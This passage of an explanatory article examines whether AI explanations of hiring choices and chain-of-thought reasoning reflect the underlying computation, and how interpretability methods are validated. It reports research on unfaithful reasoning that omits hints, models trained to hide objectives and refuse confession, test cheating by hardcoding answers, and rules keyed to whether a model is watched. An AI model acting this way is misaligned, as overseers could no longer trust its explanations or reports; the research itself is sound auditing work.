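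The true rate of mentions in that setting is probably below about 5%, by the rule of three, because there were none in 63 cases. If the model's output was partly random, a few of the 63 decisions might have reversed anyway, so the name may not have caused every reversal. But chance would not produce a 10-point gap in a consistent direction.

For open models, the researchers could also confirm the cause from inside. They found a direction for race and another for gender by subtracting average activations, as with a probe. Along each direction, they then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

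new activation = activation − (its reading − midpoint) × direction

If the averages for the two groups are 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4, and the edit moves a résumé at 5.5 to 4. This edit, described earlier, nearly eliminated the bias. It also reduced a bias that did not depend on names. Some résumés had no demographic details except membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or at a mostly white university, such as Emory. The models favoured résumés that listed the historically Black colleges. An edit built from other data about race weakened this preference, so the models were probably inferring race from the college.

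Claude's weights are private, so the researchers could not make this edit for the 63 résumés. They changed the signal in the text instead, which is enough to show that the signal mattered.

In the warehouse case, the model's reasoning might cover forklifts, shift planning and years of service, and every statement might be true of the second applicant. Even if swapping the names would have made the model pick the first applicant, an employer could read all of the reasoning without finding that out.

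### When the written steps drive the answer

The hiring researchers suggest that explanations may be especially unreliable in résumé screening, because a model can easily reach a decision and then write a plausible explanation for it. When a problem takes several steps, the text may be more closely tied to the answer. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so it may need the written steps to solve such a problem.

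In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Jia and Mu tested whether a model's written steps affect its final answer. They collected problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the final answer stayed correct, the corrupted step had not controlled it, but if the model followed the error to a wrong answer, the text had helped determine the answer.

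Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on questions about general and academic knowledge, and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the errors in the school problems were changed numbers or operations, while those in the other sets were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore tested both kinds of error on easy and hard arithmetic.

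| Share of cases in which the model followed the error | School mathematics | Hard multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty raised the rate for both. The kind of error also mattered a great deal on the hard arithmetic but much less on most other tasks. In another comparison, which kept the format the same and varied only the subject, the model followed the error in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on miscellaneous facts about the world. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model, but it was weaker and less regular in a DeepSeek model that had learned to check its own reasoning.

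The exact percentages are less certain. Two people labelled a sample by hand and judged that many of the supposed failures on the hard tasks were correct. In a random part of that sample, their figure for the hard tasks was 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. Their figures for knowledge questions and school mathematics were 15% and 0%, so the order stayed the same.

Šekrst compares a strong model's written reasoning to a press release issued after the decision. The comparison is fair for Gemma's reasoning on school mathematics but poor for hard arithmetic, where changing one number in that reasoning usually changed the result.

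A step can control the answer without accurately showing how the system reached it. In the cosine example, Claude wrote 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5. A researcher who changed the 0.8 to 0.6 might well have got 3 instead of 4, which would be evidence that the text mattered. But the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion, not from calculating a cosine. Jia and Mu claim only that the text constrains what comes next.

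This distinction also helps explain an apparent conflict with the hint experiments. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions, where their reasoning might have been expected to be more faithful. Harder problems may make a model depend more on what it writes and make it more likely to use a hint, without making it more likely to mention the hint.

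### Spotting the steps that matter

Even when some of the text controls the answer, a reader may look at the wrong part. In one of the small models that Du and colleagues tested, only about 2% of the written steps clearly changed the odds of the final answer. As described earlier, other language models had trouble identifying these steps by reading the text.

The best untrained judge scored about one-ninth of what a near-perfect judge would have scored. A perfect score was out of reach because the measurements contain random error. Judges with special training picked the 0.5% of steps that seemed most important in each set of solutions. In solutions with a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of their picks mattered, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions that ended correctly, where the practical limit was about 72%. These figures are for new problems of the kinds used in the training.

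Part of the success with wrong answers may have come from guessing the last step, since the small model often made up its wrong answer there.

A step can also be necessary without counting as important on this measure. To evaluate "true and not false", a model must work out that "not false" is true. But if it would write that line every time, seeing the line doesn't change the odds of the final answer. The measure identifies steps that changed the course of a solution, so a judge looking for logically essential steps would be answering a different question. All the judges were language models, and people might do better or worse.

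### Looking for unfaithful reasoning in the activations

If a system's written explanations are unreliable, readings of its internal state might show which ones to distrust. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a detector built on the Jacobian lens.

The researchers started with pairs of written reasoning for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. They divided each text into five stages and, for every stage and layer, subtracted the average activations of the unfaithful text from those of the faithful one. They then used the lens to find the words that best matched the difference. On one data set, the words that best separated the two groups included "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new piece of reasoning, the detector measures how strongly its activations match such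 words, where in the network they match, and how the match changes from stage to stage. A simple formula combines these measurements into a probability that the reasoning is faithful.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five data sets, the detector averaged 0.749 with activations from a Qwen model and 0.737 with activations from a Llama model. The best rival method averaged 0.655 for Qwen and 0.644 for Llama. Small language models that judged the text alone averaged about 0.58 and 0.50.

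Suppose the detector correctly classifies 75% of faithful explanations and 75% of unfaithful ones, and that one explanation in ten is unfaithful. Out of 1,000 explanations, it would flag 75 of the 100 unfaithful ones and 225 of the 900 faithful ones, so three-quarters of its 300 warnings would be false alarms. An employer could use it to decide which explanations to examine more closely, but not to reject any of them.

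A more basic problem is that the detector does not always observe the model that wrote the explanation. The researchers took finished texts from a range of models, fed each text to both Qwen and Llama, and recorded their activations. Llama 3.1 8B had written some of the texts itself. For the rest, which other models had written, the activations come from a model reading the explanation, and the data do not include the computation that produced it.

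The labels also came from the text. In four of the data sets, experts had read the reasoning and judged its faithfulness. In the fifth, BonaFide, every answer followed a misleading hint, and the label depended on whether the text stated this. Of its 1,016 examples, which came from ten models, 87.5% did not. That percentage describes the make-up of the test set, not how often any one model conceals a hint. The detector predicts such labels better than competing methods do. To show that the method detects a difference between a model's computation and its words, Wang and colleagues would have to apply it to activations recorded while that model was writing.

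### How people explain their choices

Psychologists have found a similar gap in people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left got 12%. Shoppers explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly, almost everyone denied that position had played a part. The second applicant's résumé also came last, and a model that favoured the last item it read could have chosen her for that reason and still cited her experience.

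Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment in which participants read a file on a woman applying to work at a crisis centre and then rated her. The files differed in details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had been in a car accident. Participants said how much each detail had affected them, and another group, who had not read the file, guessed how much such details would affect someone. The two groups gave very similar answers, and for most of the ratings neither group's answers correlated much with the measured effects. Participants seemed to be applying common beliefs about what influences people, which the other group could apply equally well. Their reports were accurate for one rating, her intelligence, perhaps because the common belief about academic records is right.

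In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the wrong photograph had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

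Šekrst recounts a more extreme case from Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When the right half received a written instruction to walk, the patient got up. The left half, which controls speech, had not received the instruction, but the patient still gave a fluent reason for getting up.

These experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation can come from something with little access to the cause of its decision. A model's wrong explanation is therefore not, by itself, evidence of deceit. The experiments also give some support to the view that models shouldn't be held to a standard of self-knowledge that recruiters don't meet.

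But the comparison can't show that models and people go wrong for the same reason. Models learn to explain from human writing, so their explanations would resemble ours even if a completely different process produced them. Choice blindness also differs from explaining a real choice, because the experimenter gave people false evidence of what they had chosen. The closest counterpart is Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", in which Claude claimed to have intended a word that he had inserted. Neither experiment shows that explanations of real choices are wrong.

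Human reports also vary in quality. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more accurately when they talk aloud during a task than when they explain it afterwards. Chain of thought is similar in that a model writes it during the task and it can contribute to the answer. But a person talking through a problem has thoughts to report as they occur, whereas text a model writes during a task may not describe its computation, as with the model that wrote 0.8 for the cosine.

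### Leaving out a cause or getting it wrong

Most of the experiments on hints and hiring show that an explanation left something out, but not that it was false. Every explanation leaves things out. For example, saying that a match lit because someone struck it omits the role of oxygen, but it is still true.

This is a reasonable defence of some of the hint results. A model might start from the suggested answer, find a sound argument for it, and then choose the answer because of that argument. An explanation that gave the argument but left out the hint would then be incomplete but true. Brevity is a weaker defence, because in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

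The defence doesn't apply to two of the examples, where the available evidence suggests that the model's explanation described something that did not happen. For the sum of 36 and 59, the model described a carrying step that the researchers could not find. For the cosine, it presented a number taken from the user as the result of a calculation.

The hiring decisions fall in between. Suppose that the system offered an interview for one of the 63 résumés under one name but rejected it under another, giving too little senior experience as the reason. The level of experience may have contributed to the rejection, but it was not enough to cause one, because the same résumé had earned an interview under the other name. Even if every word of the explanation were accurate, a reader would wrongly conclude that the system rejects any applicant with this experience.

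Whether an explanation is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. If the employer only wants an argument for interviewing the second applicant, "more relevant experience" may be enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using explanations roughly like this, as arguments for a person to weigh, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The first applicant wants to know what made the difference between him and the second, and even a true explanation doesn't answer his question if it leaves that out.

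Researchers could test whether a model's explanations reflect what it computed, without requiring every explanation to be complete. They would collect two groups of hiring decisions in which the model picks an applicant and credits her experience. In one group, removing the internal pattern for her name reverses the choice. In the other, removing that pattern changes nothing, but removing the pattern for her experience reverses the choice. A reader would then see only the explanations and guess which group each came from. If the guesses were no better than chance, the explanations would carry no usable information about whether the name had mattered.

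If the reader did better, researchers would still need the control that Nisbett and Wilson used. A second model would see the same résumés and choices and explain the choices without access to the first model's activations. If the second model's explanations were equally informative, the first model would only be making the same guess as an outsider. If the first model's explanations were clearly better, even for influences that no one had trained it to disclose, that would be strong evidence that they draw on its computation. The test would have to include the large models that employers use, because the September experiments studied the reasoning only of models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

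## Can a reading of the network be shown to be right?

A reading of the network is an account of what some part of it computes. Nobody can check a reading of a general-purpose model against an answer key, because training formed the model's criteria and no one wrote them down. A reading can therefore be wrong even if it is clear and detailed. For example, a checker might remove the internal pattern she believes represents an applicant's name and find that the model changes its choice. She has learned something about the name only if she found the right pattern.

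Researchers have no answer key to check a reading of a network against, but they can test the method that produced it. They can try the method on a network with nothing to find, run it twice and compare the results, change the activations and observe the effect, or plant an answer themselves and see whether the method finds it.

### Networks with nothing to find

One of the best-known controls tests saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. People often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and redrew the maps. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when the weights are replaced. For example, the simplest kind of map for a tiny network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is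 the pair (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map.

Some methods passed, but two popular ones, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing because it matches the bird the reader can see in the picture.

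*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) pointed out a weakness in the control itself. If a picture contains one object, good and bad maps may both highlight it. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures with two objects where only one determined the label. A fair control needs inputs on which right and wrong readings would look different.

The same idea has since raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, which produce dictionaries of features from a model's activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on activations from Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and from copies with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of the features, and the researchers measured how well each label predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, the labels for the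 random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

These labels described real patterns. A random network scrambles its input, but the word "warehouse" still produces a different pattern from the word "poetry", and an autoencoder can find that pattern. When the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found a difference that the usual scores did not capture. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random networks they mostly kept responding to one word or a few. A feature labelled "warehouse" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about warehouse work.

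Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept its directions close to a random start, and trained the rest. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. These close scores are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem, because the best of the restricted versions could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

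In their other experiment, the correct answers were known. They made up 3,200 feature directions, mixed about 20 of them at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and tested whether four kinds of autoencoder could recover the original directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of them, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. If a model's response to a particular surname is rare, an autoencoder could miss it while still describing most of the model's activity well.

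In neuroscience, the cautionary tale is a dead salmon. In 2009, researchers put one in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately tested a great many places without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks and proposes to compare every finding with what the same method finds in randomised copies of the network:

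p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the real network and about 0.09 if eight do. The paper applied this test to linear probes. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative beat guessing in every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

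Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on copies whose layers have random weights can also support a reading. In a small Pythia model, probes predicted where places are on the map, and by the final layers they clearly did better than probes on the copies. But passing this test shows only that training added some information, not that the model uses it.

### Running the method twice

If a reading of a network is right, a second reading made the same way should usually agree with it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by comparing two autoencoders trained on the same activations, with only their random starting weights different. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with the most similar feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical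 directions and 0 means directions at right angles. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and when they compared nine runs, about 35% of the features appeared in just one.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature's nearest counterpart in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A reader who saw only the first run's dictionary would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

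Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

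The unstable features were also less arbitrary than they looked. Suppose one run finds three directions at right angles:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another run finds

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between them is 2/3, so they share no features under the 0.7 threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs but together occupied much the same region in every run. The region is therefore a property of the network, but how the dictionary divides it depends partly on the random starting weights.

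A missing feature is therefore hard for the employer to interpret. If one dictionary contains nothing about applicants' names, a dictionary from another run might. Agreement between runs is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that a reading is right. Guided Backpropagation, for example, produces almost the same map every time, even after the network has lost everything it learned.

### What a successful swap proves

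A successful intervention can show that a pattern affects the output, which controls and repeated runs can't do. It doesn't settle whether the pattern normally causes that output, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose that the model picks the second applicant because of her name, and that three activations are involved. Activation c is 1 because of the name. Activation a is 1 when the second applicant has more experience and −1 when the first has, but no later layer uses it. Activation b is 0 on every ordinary prompt, although later layers would react if it changed. A positive score favours the second applicant, and the network computes

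score = c + 2b

She does have more experience, so a is 1, b is 0, and the score is 1.

A researcher looking for where the model represents experience notices that the sum a + b tracks it perfectly. The sum is −1 when the first applicant has more experience, so she tests her reading by lowering both activations equally until the sum is −1, which leaves a at 0 and b at −1. The score drops to −1 and the model picks the first applicant. The sum tracked experience, and changing it changed the choice, but the model had been choosing by the name. The edit worked through a connection that the model doesn't normally use.

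Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2023, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists them among the limits of causal methods. In the example, the researcher could catch the mistake by changing a and b separately, or by noticing that b never equals −1 on a real prompt. But in a language model, a pattern may be spread over thousands of activations, and it isn't obvious which ones to change separately.

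An edit is stronger evidence for a reading when it has several specific effects. When Anthropic replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, four different answers changed to the right ones for China. Editing a connection the model doesn't normally use would be very unlikely to do that. Reversing a choice between two applicants is much weaker evidence than producing the right currency, because the choice has only two possible outcomes.

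An edit that doesn't change the decision is also ambiguous, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a part that researchers remove. The model might still pick the second applicant after the checker removes the pattern for her name, even if her name caused the original choice.

A researcher who tries to match an entire algorithm to a network has to decide which combination of activations counts as each step. If she allows very complicated combinations, the mapping from activations to steps can do the computing that she credits to the network. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with combinations this complicated, such methods can find an algorithm even in a random network.

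### Networks with a written answer

Researchers can test a method for interpreting networks on one built to work in a known way. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program, such as one that counts how often a letter has appeared so far, into the weights of a small transformer. If a method then identifies a part of the network as involved in the counting when it plays no role, researchers can see the error. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), researchers have used compiled networks to check techniques for finding circuits.

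But compiled networks differ from trained ones in important ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that they often have more layers than they need and use much longer lists of numbers for each token. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of 86 programs, is meant to be more realistic. Its makers trained a compressed network until interventions on it had the same effects as interventions on the compiled original.

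A method that fails on such a network has a clear fault, so the tests are good at exposing bad methods. Passing them is weaker evidence that a method works on a general-purpose model. A short program has a few definite steps, while the model that compared the two résumés also does unrelated tasks such as translating poems, and its preference may not correspond to any program a person would write. Researchers could instead use a trained network that someone has already decoded, like the one that learned modular addition, but they would then be checking the method against another person's reading.

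### Models with a planted secret

A more realistic test is to train a language model to have a hidden objective and ask people who don't know the objective to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this when asked. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, which an employer normally can't do, while the fourth could only send it messages. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the result doesn't show that reading the network was enough, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

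Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. The agent then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

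With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text, outside the usual chat format, from a wide range of automatically written prompts, and did not look inside the network. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, especially those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. With the models most thoroughly trained not to confess, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

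The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. An autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might find more with the same tools.

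An employer would also need to know how often the agent accuses models that have no hidden behaviour. The benchmark doesn't measure this, because all 56 of its models had one. False accusations are a real risk. When one of the tools changed models' activations to push them towards honesty, they often admitted to faults they didn't have. With that tool, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

### From planted behaviour to natural behaviour

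Nobody planted the preference that decided the warehouse job. Success at finding planted behaviour is useful to the employer only if criteria that arose naturally are about as easy to find, and recent experiments give reason to doubt that they are.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained the same habits into models in different ways and compared how easily four tools could find them. One habit was favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, and another was mentioning submarines in any military discussion. The models had about a billion weights each. Most earlier work added such habits in a short extra round of training devoted to them. Szablewski and colleagues used this method and also repeated a stage of the model's original training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the habit mixed into the data. To make the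 comparison fair, they adjusted the training until the versions of each model showed the habit about equally often.

The tools' success still varied widely between versions. Versions with the habit mixed into the original training were often harder to read. The hardest were usually models that had learned the habit by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. No training method consistently produced the versions that were easiest to read, and the pattern changed with the habit, the tool and the model.

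A preference for certain names probably resembles a habit mixed into ordinary training more than one added in a short extra round, because it would have formed gradually from a great deal of text. The usual tests may therefore make the tools look better than they are. But a large model might rely on a natural criterion constantly and represent it more clearly than any of these small planted habits, a case the experiments don't cover.

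Planting a behaviour can also disturb the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should show the planted behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and show no obvious artificial signs in its outputs or activations. None of the four earlier projects it compares, including the one by Marks and colleagues, had fully reported whether the activations still looked natural. A tool that finds the planted behaviour may be detecting traces of the extra training, which a criterion that developed naturally wouldn't leave.

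### Predictions made in advance

One way to check a reading of a natural model is to test it against what the model does next. If the reading is right, it should help people predict the model's decisions on inputs no one has tried.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) scored readings this way, but on rules they had planted themselves. They trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that used one to four of ten fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and its real rule might depend on how closely people are watching, whether a log is running, and how high the risk is. Some versions learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite fields the rule didn't use.

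A language model received ten inputs, the decisions on them and the output of one tool, and wrote down its best guess at the rule. A second model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. When the network's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any method that examined its internals. When they were missing or misleading, methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly each field affects the answer, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

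Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measured. Gradients tracked the fields that drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input. The same confusion could easily arise with a résumé, where a readout that contains "experience" and "gap" may show only that the résumé mentions them.

They also prove a limit on how far a reading can improve the best possible predictions:

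gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

*I* is the information the reading adds about the model's next answer, beyond what the earlier decisions, the model's own explanation and the new input provide. If *I* is 0, the reading can't help predict that answer, however insightful it seems. If *I* is 0.02 (in units based on natural logarithms), the reading can improve prediction accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

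A similar test could be used on the warehouse employer's model without any planted rule. One team would study the network and predict in advance for which of 1,000 new pairs of résumés swapping the names will reverse the model's choice. A second team, with no stake in the method, would choose the pairs, run the model and score the predictions. Suppose 50 choices reverse. Predicting that none will reverse would be right 95% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. If the first team names 50 pairs and 30 of them reverse, that is twelve times the 2.5 that random picking would find on average.

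That score would still need to be compared with the score of people who had seen only the model's past choices. If they also found 30, reading the network added nothing. The second team should include pairs on which competing readings disagree. It should also ask for predictions about the effects of internal edits that nobody has tried, since predicting choices correctly wouldn't be enough to show how the model reached them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to score all these predictions together, as the average error over a range of questions that researchers specify openly, including questions about interventions.

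Only the company and the people it gives access to can read a private model's activations. Outsiders could still choose the résumés, hold the company's predictions until the model has run, and publish the score.
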